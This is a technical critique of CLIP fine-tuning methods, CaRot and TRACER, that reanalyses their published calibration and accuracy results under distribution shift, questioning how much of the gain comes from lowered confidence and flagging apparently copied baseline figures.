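Averaging CaRot's weights with the zero-shot weights raises its OOD accuracy from 62.55% to 63.81% and leaves its average OOD ECE at 0.0791. ImageNet accuracy falls from 83.13% to 82.36%. FLYP gains more from averaging and reaches 63.42% OOD accuracy, so CaRot loses most of its accuracy lead over FLYP.

The published paper reports one coefficient per method, but the February version contains the sweep over $\alpha$ that the published one lacks. These are the values for the earlier form of CaRot and for FLYP:

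| $\alpha$ | CaRot: ImageNet accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE | FLYP: OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.84 | 60.39 | 0.0733 | 60.63 | 0.1132 |
| 0.3 | 77.05 | 63.08 | 0.0727 | 63.33 | 0.1181 |
| 0.5 | 80.40 | 64.44 | 0.0759 | 64.23 | 0.1327 |
| 0.7 | 82.40 | 64.36 | 0.0805 | 63.42 | 0.1530 |
| 1 (no averaging) | 83.37 | 62.22 | 0.0916 | 59.46 | 0.1831 |

Under distribution shift, averaged CaRot with $\alpha = 0.3$ is as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP and almost 5 points more accurate. On ImageNet, however, it is about 6 points less accurate than CaRot without averaging.

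The sweep also casts doubt on the averaged baselines. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a model is 90% zero-shot CLIP, so its ECE should be close to zero-shot CLIP's. CaRot's is, but FLYP's is far higher at nearly the same accuracy. FT has an accuracy of 71.57% on ImageNet but an ECE of 0.7115, which implies a mean confidence close to zero. The zero-shot classifier in FT's average most likely lacked CLIP's logit scale of about 100. The published paper's ECE of 0.1209 for averaged FT matches $\alpha = 0.7$ in this sweep, so part of the improvement from averaging may come from wrongly scaled logits that happen to reduce overconfidence. Fitting a temperature largely corrects such errors, so averaged models are easier to compare afterward.

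### The dispute in review

One reviewer of the February version thought temperature scaling was more practical because CaRot requires extra computation, and doubted that people would adopt CaRot for the improvement that remains after scaling. Another called the improvements after scaling very minor. In *General Response*, Oh and colleagues reply that CaRot also improves accuracy, that the two methods can complement each other, and that temperature scaling becomes unreliable when the validation data don't resemble the test data. They ran their experiment with a long-tailed ImageNet to demonstrate the last point.

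In that experiment, temperature scaling raises CaRot's OOD ECE from 0.0877 to 0.0982. This supports the warning about scaling, but the experiment is weak evidence for CaRot because plain FLYP, with no scaling and no teacher, has an OOD ECE of 0.0929 and an accuracy only half a point lower. The calibration results also count against the claim that CaRot and temperature scaling complement each other, since standard scaling worsens CaRot's calibration under shift on the full ImageNet too.

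The accuracy argument is better, but weight averaging also makes FT and FLYP more accurate, and it is nearly as cheap as scaling. The February version gives results for models averaged at $\alpha = 0.5$ and then scaled:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT, averaged and scaled | 80.43 | 63.50 | 0.0423 | 0.0904 |
| FLYP, averaged and scaled | 81.02 | 64.23 | 0.0441 | 0.0856 |
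| CaRot (February), averaged and scaled | 80.40 | 64.43 | 0.0453 | 0.0774 |
| CaRot (published), neither | 83.13 | 62.55 | 0.0470 | 0.0791 |

On these numbers, the reviewers were mostly right about calibration. Averaging and scaling an existing FLYP model brings its OOD ECE within 0.01 of CaRot's without retraining. The resulting model is also 1.7 points more accurate on the shifted sets than published CaRot.

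CaRot is still the better choice for someone who also cares about accuracy on ImageNet, where it leads that FLYP model by 2 points. But they would have to leave CaRot unscaled, and if they had only ImageNet data, they would have reason to scale it, because scaling improves its ECE on ImageNet.

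## Do the two quantities in the bound predict calibration on shifted images?

The bound behind CaRot holds for every model, so it cannot show that calibration under shift improves when the smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, rises or when ID calibration error falls. Either change could still help in practice. As evidence that both do, Oh and colleagues present a correlation across small synthetic networks and ablations on CLIP that add or remove parts of the loss. The ablations provide almost no evidence that raising $\sigma_{\min}$ helps. ID ECE predicts OOD ECE fairly well while models are overconfident on ImageNet, but poorly after they become underconfident there.

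### The synthetic test

The synthetic task has two classes and 1,000 Gaussian features, 800 informative about the label and 200 noise. Oh and colleagues randomly flipped 15% of the labels in the training and test sets. They made the OOD test set from the ID test set by shifting the means of 400 informative features and halving the values of the other 400. They say the features with shifted means no longer correlate with the label.

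They trained three-layer networks on this task with an orthogonality penalty on the last weight matrix, with self-distillation, with both, or with neither. Self-distillation here uses a finished network as the teacher for a new one of the same design, instead of CaRot's moving average. Varying the strength of the two terms gave 111 networks in total. These are the best cases, averaged over three runs:

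| Training | ID $\sigma_{\min}$ | ID ECE | OOD mean squared error | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0887 | 0.1666 | 0.2581 | 0.2477 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 4.9630 | 0.1528 | 0.1932 | 0.1781 |
| Self-distillation | 3.1354 | 0.1308 | 0.2170 | 0.1720 |
| Both | 6.5961 | 0.1391 | 0.1877 | 0.1596 |

They standardized $1/\sigma_{\min}$ and ID ECE across the 111 networks and averaged the two for each network. They report that this average correlates strongly with both OOD mean squared error and OOD ECE, and conclude that the theorem "empirically holds".

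A correlation can't confirm an upper bound, because two networks can fall very different distances below the same bound. The average also weights the two quantities equally, although the $\sigma_{\min}$ term is much larger than the ID error in the theorem.

Averaging also makes it unclear which quantity predicts OOD ECE. If OOD ECE were perfectly correlated with ID ECE, and $\sigma_{\min}$ were uncorrelated with both, the average would still have a correlation of 0.71 with OOD ECE. Separate correlations for the two quantities, or a regression on both, would be more informative.

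The best cases offer some evidence that $\sigma_{\min}$ predicts OOD calibration. Adding the penalty to self-distillation doubled $\sigma_{\min}$ and lowered OOD ECE from 0.1720 to 0.1596. ID ECE rose slightly, so it can't explain the improvement. But the penalty by itself also lowered ID ECE, and self-distillation by itself also raised $\sigma_{\min}$, so neither term isolates one quantity. If "best" means best OOD results, the combination also had an advantage in selection, because its two adjustable strengths probably gave more networks to choose from.

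The shifted data also violate the theorem's condition of matching marginals, since 800 of the 1,000 input features change in mean or scale. If half of the informative features really lose their link with the label, the probability of a label given the features probably changes too, which would violate the covariate-shift assumption. The correlation may hold often enough to be useful, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

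#### What the label noise does

The flipped labels make this mostly a test of overconfidence. No network can have an expected accuracy above 85% on the test examples, so a network that is certain of every prediction has an ECE of at least about 0.15. The baseline's ID ECE is 0.1666.

Its OOD results fit the same picture. If a network outputs only 0 or 1, its ECE and its mean squared error both equal its error rate, and the baseline's values of 0.2477 and 0.2581 are nearly equal. One can go a little further by assuming that each network makes all its OOD predictions with the same confidence. The two OOD columns then determine both its confidence and its accuracy:

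| Training | Estimated OOD confidence | Estimated OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.98 | 73 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 0.98 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 0.92 | 75 |
| Both | 0.96 | 80 |

This is rough, and it assumes that all the values in each row of the original results come from the same networks. If it holds, the penalty made the networks more accurate without making them less confident, while self-distillation mainly lowered their confidence. Both changes reduce ECE in an overconfident network.

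### Why the singular values exceed 1

The theorem's $\sigma_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1, yet the values for the synthetic networks run from 2.09 to 6.60. The likely reason is in the measurements on CLIP, where Oh and colleagues plot the singular values of $\bar{I}^\top \bar{I}$. Each row of $\bar{I}$ holds the standardized features of one of $N$ images. The covariance matrix in the theorem is

$$\tilde{\Sigma}_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bar{I}^\top \bar{I}$$

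The description of the plot does not mention dividing by $N$, and the axis is in units of 100. Without the division, every singular value would be $N$ times too large. If the plot uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, for example, a plotted value of 100 would correspond to a true $\sigma_{\min}$ of 0.002. With 512 features, the term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ would be 256,000.

The same convention would explain the synthetic values. With 10,000 test examples, even the largest would become 0.00066. This correction would not change the correlation, because dividing every network's $\sigma_{\min}$ by the same number has no effect after standardization. But it would make the theorem's upper limit thousands of times larger than the limit calculated from the reported values.

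### Raising the smallest singular value in CLIP

The CLIP plot compares contrastive fine-tuning with and without the orthogonality penalty. The penalty makes the 20 smallest singular values larger, as intended. To see whether this improves calibration, one can use the ablations that Oh and colleagues ran on ViT-B/16:

| Base loss | Orthogonality penalty | Self-distillation | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE |
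|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | no | 81.53 | 0.0884 | 57.50 | 0.2186 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | 81.45 | 0.0874 | 59.10 | 0.2051 |
| Cross-entropy | no | yes | 82.18 | 0.0601 | 60.73 | 0.1698 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | yes | 82.20 | 0.0634 | 60.11 | 0.1762 |
| Contrastive | no | no | 82.69 | 0.0635 | 59.40 | 0.1836 |
| Contrastive | yes | no | 82.51 | 0.0651 | 59.51 | 0.1803 |
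| Contrastive | no | yes | 83.03 | 0.0523 | 62.28 | 0.0772 |
| Contrastive | yes | yes | 83.13 | 0.0470 | 62.55 | 0.0791 |

With the contrastive loss, the penalty lowers OOD ECE by 0.0033 without self-distillation and raises it by 0.0019 when self-distillation is used. Both changes are within the random variation that Nam and colleagues measured between training runs. Self-distillation alone lowers OOD ECE by 0.1064, about thirty times the reduction from the penalty alone.

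The penalty has a larger effect with cross-entropy, where it lowers OOD ECE from 0.2186 to 0.2051. But OOD accuracy also rises by 1.6 points, and accuracy plus ECE stays at about 0.80. The model seems to have become more accurate but no less confident, as in the synthetic estimate. Adding the penalty to self-distillation again worsens OOD ECE, from 0.1698 to 0.1762.

Oh and colleagues write that all three parts of CaRot improve both accuracy and calibration under shift. The penalty does so only without self-distillation. They speculate that features made more diverse by the penalty could be sensitive to noise unless self-distillation constrains them. If so, the penalty should help calibration more when combined with self-distillation, but with both base losses it helps less.

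Changing the strength of the penalty makes little difference either. With self-distillation, OOD ECE stays between 0.0772 and 0.0798 for every penalty weight from 0 to 1.0, and is lowest at 0. Oh and colleagues report that adding the penalty to the text encoder's projection worsened OOD ECE by about 0.02, a bigger change than the image-side penalty produced in any of the ablations.

#### Penalizing the singular value directly

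An orthogonal projection is only an indirect way to raise $\sigma_{\min}$, so Oh and colleagues also tried a version of CaRot whose loss includes $-\sigma_{\min}$ itself. Its OOD ECE was 0.0770 and its OOD accuracy 62.40%. A fair baseline for the penalty is the contrastive model with self-distillation but no penalty, which scored 0.0772 and 62.28%. The direct penalty improved OOD ECE over that baseline by 0.0002, and it takes more compute than the orthogonality penalty. Oh and colleagues call both kinds of penalty effective, but they compare against FLYP (0.1836 and 59.40%), which also lacks self-distillation.

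The lack of effect may have a technical cause. CLIP's ViT-B/16 outputs 512 features, and the training batches contain 512 images. After subtracting the mean of each feature, 512 images can span at most 511 directions, so the smallest singular value of a single batch is always zero. If the direct penalty used one standardized batch at a time, it could not have provided any training signal. Using more images per estimate would avoid this.

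The case against $\sigma_{\min}$ would be stronger with its values for all of these models. The plot shows that it increases under the orthogonality penalty, but the increase may have been too small to matter. The penalty also limits the largest singular values, so it does not isolate the effect of the smallest.

One detail does count in favour of $\sigma_{\min}$. Oh and colleagues used it to choose the self-distillation weight, and their choice, 1.5, has an OOD ECE within 0.001 of the best they found. Perhaps self-distillation raises $\sigma_{\min}$ in CLIP as it did in the synthetic networks. In that case, $\sigma_{\min}$ could help identify good models even if raising it by other means does not improve calibration.

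### ImageNet calibration as a predictor

ID ECE looks more promising at first. Across the five fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models (FT, LP-FT, FLYP, Lipsum-FT and CaRot), its correlation with OOD ECE is 0.91, or 0.81 with zero-shot CLIP included. Five or six models are very few, but the correlation is positive, as the bound suggests.

The relationship is much weaker among models chosen for having similar ID ECE. All of these values come from Oh and colleagues:

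| Model | ImageNet ECE | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP, temperature-scaled | 0.0392 | 0.1217 |
| LP-FT, temperature-scaled | 0.0382 | 0.0979 |
| CaRot with label smoothing instead of self-distillation | 0.0475 | 0.1262 |
| CaRot | 0.0470 | 0.0791 |
| CaRot on ResNet-50 | 0.0471 | 0.1714 |

CaRot has practically the same ImageNet ECE on ResNet-50 as on ViT-B/16, but more than twice the OOD ECE. The ResNet-50 model loses 33 points of accuracy under shift and the ViT-B/16 model only 21, so its confidence would have to fall much further to stay calibrated. (The paper's detailed ResNet-50 results repeat the ImageNet-A value for ImageNet-Sketch, apparently by mistake. The average implies about 0.146 for ImageNet-Sketch.)

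The size of the improvement in ID ECE is also a poor predictor of the improvement in OOD ECE. Adding self-distillation to cross-entropy training lowers ID ECE by 0.028 and OOD ECE by 0.049. Adding it to contrastive training lowers ID ECE by only 0.011 but OOD ECE by 0.106.

#### Varying the strength of self-distillation

The most revealing results come from changing the weight of self-distillation while keeping the rest of the loss the same. The rows below are in order of ECE without self-distillation:

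| Test set | Weight 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0651 | 0.0482 | **0.0388** | 0.0470 | 0.0634 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.0910 | 0.0599 | **0.0405** | 0.0575 | 0.0785 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.1104 | 0.0791 | 0.0544 | **0.0367** | 0.0467 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.2132 | 0.1533 | 0.0914 | **0.0699** | 0.0796 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2411 | 0.1960 | 0.1481 | 0.1075 | **0.0829** |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2459 | 0.2002 | 0.1640 | 0.1240 | **0.1030** |
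| OOD average | 0.1803 | 0.1377 | 0.0997 | 0.0791 | **0.0781** |

Raising the weight from 1.0 to 2.0 worsens ImageNet ECE from 0.0388 to 0.0634 but improves OOD ECE from 0.0997 to 0.0781. The models with weights of 0 and 2.0 have almost the same ImageNet ECE, but OOD ECE at 2.0 is less than half its value at 0. Across all five weights, the correlation between ImageNet ECE and OOD ECE is only 0.37.

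Self-distillation in CaRot is meant to reduce the ID calibration error in the bound. Choosing its weight by ID ECE would therefore seem reasonable, but this would select 1.0, and the resulting model would be worse calibrated under shift than Lipsum-FT, whose OOD ECE is 0.0914. The bound gives no reason to expect a trade-off between ID and OOD calibration, since a lower ID error lowers the bound's right side. Oh and colleagues nevertheless describe the pattern as an inevitable trade-off between adapting to ImageNet and generalizing beyond it.

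Self-distillation gives the student softer targets, so a higher weight should make it less confident. The weights at which ECE is lowest suggest that this is happening. On ImageNet and ImageNet-R, where the model was initially only slightly overconfident, ECE is lowest at a weight of 1.0 and then rises, presumably because the model has become underconfident. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, ECE is lowest at 1.5. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where the model was initially most overconfident, ECE is still falling at 2.0.

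A general reduction in confidence would produce this order. It would also explain why ID ECE predicts OOD ECE across the five fine-tuning methods but not within this sweep. ECE has no sign, so a model that is 6 points overconfident gets the same ECE as one that is 6 points underconfident. Among overconfident models, a lower ID ECE means lower confidence, which improves calibration under shift. For models underconfident on ImageNet, lower confidence raises ID ECE but can still reduce their overconfidence on harder images.

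The sweep has one inconsistency, but it doesn't affect this reading. The appendix's results for a weight of 1.5, including an OOD ECE of 0.0772, match those of the model without the orthogonality penalty, while the main text gives an OOD ECE of 0.0791 for the model with the penalty. Each of the six test sets has its minimum at the same weight with either set of numbers. Only the minimum of the OOD average changes, from a weight of 2.0 with the main text's numbers to 1.5 with the appendix's.

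### How much is simply lower confidence?

A signed measure makes it possible to separate a general drop in confidence from a better response to unfamiliar images. Let $g$ be mean confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive value means overconfidence. Then

$$g_{\text{OOD}} = g_{\text{ID}} + (\text{accuracy lost under shift}) - (\text{confidence lost under shift})$$

A model can reduce $g_{\text{OOD}}$ by being less confident everywhere, by losing less accuracy, or by losing more confidence on shifted images. Only the last means that the model has become better at lowering its confidence when it is likely to be wrong on unfamiliar images.

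The two ends of the sweep allow an estimate for ObjectNet. This estimate assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level on ObjectNet. It also assumes that on ImageNet the model is overconfident at every level when the weight is 0 and underconfident at every level when the weight is 2.0.

| Self-distillation weight | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet confidence | ObjectNet accuracy | ObjectNet confidence |
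|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.547 | 0.788 |
| 2.0 | 0.827 | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.648 |

The gap on ObjectNet shrinks by 16 points. On these assumptions, 13 of them come from lower confidence on ImageNet, which carries over to ObjectNet. The smaller drop in accuracy and the larger drop in confidence from ImageNet to ObjectNet contribute between 1 and 2 points each. The 13 points are an upper limit, because this share would be smaller if the model with weight 2.0 were still overconfident on some ImageNet images.

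Temperature scaling shows this more cleanly because it leaves the features and $\sigma_{\min}$ unchanged. In *General Response*, fitting FT's temperature on noisy images instead of ordinary ones doubles its ImageNet ECE to 0.0965 but lowers its OOD ECE by a third to 0.0822. That OOD ECE is close to CaRot's 0.0791 without temperature scaling, although FT is 5 points less accurate.

#### What would separate the two explanations

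Oh and colleagues attribute CaRot's calibration to soft targets that depend on the difficulty of each image. They argue that the resulting ID calibration carries over to other distributions if the features are also diverse. Their main evidence on soft targets is that label smoothing gives a much higher OOD ECE than CaRot at the same ID ECE of about 0.047.

But two models with equal ECE can differ in mean confidence. If the label-smoothed model is overconfident on ImageNet and CaRot is underconfident, their mean confidences could be as far apart as 0.87 and 0.78. The difference is similar on ObjectNet, where their mean confidences are about 0.75 and 0.67. Stronger label smoothing might therefore have closed most of the gap in OOD ECE.

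The comparison is fairer after temperature scaling, when every model has an ImageNet ECE between 0.038 and 0.046. Adding each model's OOD ECE to its accuracy gives an estimated mean confidence on the shifted sets of 0.716 for FLYP and 0.719 for CaRot. CaRot's OOD ECE is 0.029 lower than FLYP's after scaling, a gap no larger than its 3-point lead in accuracy. On average, then, CaRot's confidence doesn't fall further than FLYP's on shifted images.

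The average hides some differences between test sets. After scaling, CaRot is less confident than FLYP by about 3 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 2 points on ObjectNet, even though it is more accurate on both. On ImageNet-R, where it is 6 points more accurate, it seems to be more confident. This is what one would expect if self-distillation helped the model match its confidence to the images, though the effect is small and the estimates are rough.

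A better test would choose a temperature for each model so that all have the same $g$ on ImageNet, then compare mean confidence and accuracy on every shifted set. If CaRot works mainly by lowering confidence, a FLYP model adjusted in this way should have the same OOD gap as CaRot, apart from the difference in accuracy. If the soft targets do more than this, CaRot's confidence should fall further than FLYP's for the same loss of accuracy. Applying the same adjustment to models with and without the orthogonality penalty, and listing $\sigma_{\min}$ for each, would test the other half of the explanation. None of this would require new training, because confidence can be measured from the existing models' logits and $\sigma_{\min}$ from their image features.

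## Does a teacher that stays closer to pretrained CLIP improve calibration?

Most of CaRot's calibration comes from self-distillation, but its EMA teacher becomes more and more like the student. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues try to prevent this with TRACER (Trajectory-Robust Anchoring for Contrastive Encoder Regularization; ICML 2026). Its teacher averages the student's weights over all of training, so it lags further behind the student. TRACER does not use a singular-value term.

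With ViT-B/16, TRACER reaches an average accuracy of 64.07% on the shifted sets and an ECE of 0.073. The paper lists 62.54% and 0.079 for CaRot, and an ECE of 0.074 for zero-shot CLIP. The gain in calibration is small, and the baseline ECE values probably come from the CaRot paper rather than from new measurements.

### What fine-tuning preserves in a linear model

TRACER's theory uses the linear model in which plain fine-tuning ends at $W_0(I-P) + W^\star$. The new solution $W^\star$ therefore replaces the pretrained weights $W_0$ only inside the subspace that the training images span. The model treats contrastive training as a regression. In a batch of $n$ image-caption pairs, the target for an image's vector is $n$ times its own caption's vector minus the sum of all $n$ caption vectors.

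One way to preserve more is to add a weight penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W - W_0 \rVert_F^2$. Another is to use pretrained CLIP as a fixed teacher, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert WX - W_0X \rVert_F^2$ for training images $X$. The fixed teacher gives

$$W = W_0(I-P) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,W_0P + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W^\star$$

Inside the subspace, this mixes old and new weights in the same proportion in every direction. With the weight penalty, the proportion depends on the data. If $s$ is the sum of the training images' squared components along a principal direction, the penalty keeps a share $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$ of the pretrained weights there. For $\lambda = 1$, the shares are:

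| Direction | Plain fine-tuning | Weight penalty | Fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the subspace ($s = 0$) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inside, rare in the data ($s = 0.1$) | 0% | 91% | 50% |
| Inside, common in the data ($s = 10$) | 0% | 9% | 50% |

The derivation in Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' appendix shows that the weight penalty, like a fixed teacher, leaves directions outside the subspace untouched, although they describe the penalty as blending old and new weights in all directions. The three methods differ only inside the subspace.

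The fixed-teacher solution also equals $(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_{\text{FT}}$, where $W_{\text{FT}}$ is the result of plain fine-tuning and $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. In this linear model, distilling from pretrained CLIP therefore gives the same encoder as WiSE-FT. The two can differ in real networks, which are not linear.

None of this theory concerns calibration. The regression has no softmax, so it does not produce probabilities. The theorems describe only where the weights end up, so any link to confidence has to come from experiments.

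### Why an EMA teacher stops regularizing

A fixed teacher always pulls the student back towards pretrained CLIP, which limits how well the student can fit the new task. A moving teacher reduces this pull. Suppose the student solves the regression fully at each step $t$, and the teacher then moves a fraction $\omega_t$ of the way towards it. Inside the subspace, the teacher's distance from $W^\star$ shrinks at every step by the factor

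$$1 - \frac{\omega_t}{1+\lambda}$$

If the fractions $\omega_t$ add up to infinity over an endless run, both teacher and student converge to $W^\star$ within the subspace. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues call this "bias-free convergence" and count it as an advantage. But since the part outside the subspace stays unchanged, the result is the plain fine-tuning solution, with none of the extra knowledge that a fixed teacher would preserve. An EMA teacher, whose $\omega_t$ is constant, leads to the same solution. Any advantage of TRACER's teacher must therefore arise before convergence.

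During a finite run, the teacher's lag behind the student matters. An EMA teacher with momentum 0.9 averages student weights that are about nine updates old, so it lags by only about nine steps if it updates at every step. Once the student changes slowly, the two models are nearly identical, their predictions agree, and the distillation loss has almost no effect. CaRot delays this by updating its teacher only every 500 steps, so the average lag is about 4,500 of its 25,000 steps.

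TRACER instead uses a weighted moving average (WMA) of every student so far. For a run of $T$ steps, with $\tilde W_t$ for the teacher, the update is

$$\tilde W_t = (1-\omega_t)\,\tilde W_{t-1} + \omega_t W_t, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\kappa(\tau_t)}{\sum_{j=0}^{t}\kappa(\tau_j)}, \qquad \tau_t = \frac{t + 0.5}{T + 1}$$

The function $\kappa$ sets how much each moment of training counts. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues choose the U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) density:

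$$\kappa(\tau) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}$$

At the end of training, the first and last tenths of the run each make up about 20% of TRACER's teacher. In an EMA teacher with momentum 0.9 and 50 updates, the first tenth makes up less than 1% and the last tenth about 41%. TRACER's final teacher lags by half the run on average, or about 12,500 steps.

The paper proves that the WMA teacher stays separate from the student at the end of a finite run, assuming the student moves steadily in one direction. The guaranteed gap is the pretrained model's weight in the teacher times the distance the student has moved. With an update at every step, that weight is only about 0.3%, so the guarantee is weak. The weight on other early students matters much more.

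### What the divergence curves show

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between teacher and student during ImageNet training. The divergence falls steadily with the EMA teacher but stays higher and more stable with the WMA teacher. The WMA teacher's predictions also have higher entropy and more moderate confidence, so it gives the student softer targets. When both teachers update at every step, the EMA teacher's divergence quickly drops to almost zero.

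This collapse also affects calibration. When the early version of CaRot updated its teacher at every step, it was no better calibrated under shift than FLYP. A teacher that lags behind the student is therefore much better than one that follows it immediately. It is less certain whether a teacher that lags even further than CaRot's would help.

The paper's comparison of features is harder to reconcile with its theory. On ImageNet validation images, TRACER's features stay above 0.97 similarity to pretrained CLIP's in every layer, whereas plain fine-tuning changes the deeper layers noticeably. The paper presents this as evidence that TRACER preserves knowledge outside the training subspace. But ImageNet validation images closely resemble the training images, so the result mostly concerns knowledge inside the subspace, which a moving teacher should eventually overwrite according to the theory.

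### The four distillation losses

TRACER adds 0.9 times the sum of four distillation losses to FLYP's contrastive loss. As before, $v_i$ and $t_i$ are the student's image and caption vectors, and a tilde marks the teacher's versions.

- Feature distillation penalizes the squared distances $\lVert \tilde v_i - v_i \rVert^2$ and $\lVert \tilde t_i - t_i \rVert^2$.
- Contrastive relational distillation is CaRot's self-distillation loss, apart from scaling.
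- Interactive contrastive learning applies the contrastive loss across the two models, matching the student's images to the teacher's captions and the student's captions to the teacher's images.
- Cross knowledge distillation computes the student's probabilities across the two models in the same way, then penalizes their KL divergence from the teacher's own probabilities.

The third loss has hard targets because it treats one pairing as entirely right and the others as entirely wrong. Only the second and fourth losses use the teacher's probabilities as soft targets. In the paper's ablation, relational distillation was the best single loss for OOD accuracy, feature distillation was the best for ECE, and using all four losses gave the best overall results.

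TRACER therefore differs from CaRot in both its losses and its teacher. The paper does not report ECE for an EMA teacher with the same four losses, the comparison that would isolate the teacher's effect on calibration.

The TRACER paper does compare accuracy with a fixed teacher, but this comparison probably doesn't isolate the teacher's effect either. On the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet, accuracy is 59.55% with the fixed teacher, 65.46% with TRACER, and 60.61% with FLYP, which has no teacher. The fixed-teacher baseline scores below FLYP, so it probably builds on a weaker fine-tuning loss. The paper doesn't report ECE for this baseline or for the weight penalty. In the closest available evidence, Nam and colleagues found that penalizing departures from zero-shot CLIP's predicted probabilities roughly halved the ECE of standard fine-tuning.

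In a small experiment with handwritten digits, both kinds of teacher preserved accuracy better than the weight penalty did. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues pretrained a small image-text model on digits, then fine-tuned it on coloured digits whose colour usually indicated the correct label. Accuracy on the original digits fell by 37.9 points with plain fine-tuning, 13.6 with the weight penalty, 1.8 with a fixed teacher and 0.1 with a moving one. The linear model suggests the opposite order for the two teachers, since a fixed teacher preserves more in that model.

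### Results on the shifted sets

| Test set (ViT-B/16) | TRACER accuracy (%) | TRACER ECE | CaRot ECE | Zero-shot ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.76 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.14 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.33 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet-A | 54.92 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.097 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.69 | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| ObjectNet | 58.26 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.078 |
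| OOD average | 64.07 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.074 |

TRACER's largest calibration gains over CaRot are on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Like CaRot, it is still worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Its average lead over zero-shot CLIP is too small to be meaningful, and the paper gives no error bars for ECE. Its lead of 0.006 over CaRot is slightly larger than the run-to-run variation that Nam and colleagues measured.

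TRACER's higher accuracy could explain its entire calibration lead over CaRot. If both models are overconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which on the OOD average is 0.714 for TRACER and 0.705 for CaRot. TRACER would then be about a point more confident than CaRot under shift, and better calibrated only because it is 1.5 points more accurate.

With ViT-L/14 the calibration advantage disappears:

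| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.55 | 0.0590 | 70.93 | 0.0711 |
| CaRot | 86.95 | 0.0349 | 74.13 | 0.0737 |
| TRACER | 86.27 | 0.0507 | 75.32 | 0.0732 |

TRACER is again more accurate under shift, but the OOD ECE values are practically equal, and CaRot is better calibrated on ImageNet.

TRACER also trains faster than CaRot, according to the paper. On one H100 GPU, an epoch takes about 16 minutes with plain fine-tuning, 22 with TRACER and 29 with CaRot. The paper attributes the difference to CaRot's singular-value term, saying its computation grows with the cube of the number of features. This explanation is doubtful because the orthogonality penalty needs just one small matrix product per step, and Oh and colleagues give cubic growth only for their alternative version, which penalizes the singular value directly.

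### Checking the baselines

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues most likely copied their baseline ECE values from Oh and colleagues. In the ViT-B/16 comparison, all 35 values for zero-shot CLIP and four fine-tuned baselines match after rounding to three decimals. For the other two encoders, all but one of the baseline values match to four decimals. The FT and LP-FT labels for ViT-L/14 also appear to be swapped in the CaRot appendix, and Asadollahzadeh and colleagues repeat the apparent swap.

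The baseline accuracies are not an independent check either. The paper describes them as averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.35 points. But of the 24 ViT-B/16 accuracies for the fine-tuned baselines, 22 differ from those in the CaRot paper by exactly 0.03 points, and the other two by 0.02. Separately trained models would not produce this pattern, so it is unclear where these numbers come from.

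Copying published baselines, though common, is risky for ECE because a different set-up can change even zero-shot CLIP's value by far more than TRACER's lead over CaRot. Measuring zero-shot CLIP again, which requires no training, would have shown whether the two papers' ECE values are comparable.

The single exception is CaRot on ResNet-50. Oh and colleagues report an ECE of 0.3435 for both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, but an OOD average of 0.1714. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues instead list an average of 0.2109, which is what the individual entries give if the repeated value is correct. TRACER's average of 0.1807 is 0.030 lower than their figure for CaRot but 0.009 higher than the original one.

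The original average is more plausible. It implies that CaRot's ECE on ImageNet-Sketch is about 0.146, which is lower than FLYP's 0.2021, as it is on all the other sets. A value of 0.3435 would make ImageNet-Sketch a large and unexplained exception. If the original average is correct, TRACER is slightly better than CaRot on ViT-B/16, no better on ViT-L/14 and slightly worse on ResNet-50.

### A stronger or slower teacher

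The paper's sweeps compare TRACER models with one another, so they do not depend on the copied baselines. The first changes the weight of the distillation losses, with ViT-B/16:

| Distillation weight | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.25 | 0.0470 | 61.86 | 0.1356 |
| 0.4 | 83.26 | 0.0394 | 63.48 | 0.0933 |
| 1.0 | 82.70 | 0.0465 | 64.10 | 0.0722 |
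| 2.0 | 81.94 | 0.0547 | 64.01 | 0.0676 |
| 5.0 | 81.08 | 0.0631 | 63.60 | 0.0670 |
| 10.0 | 80.52 | 0.0637 | 63.27 | 0.0691 |

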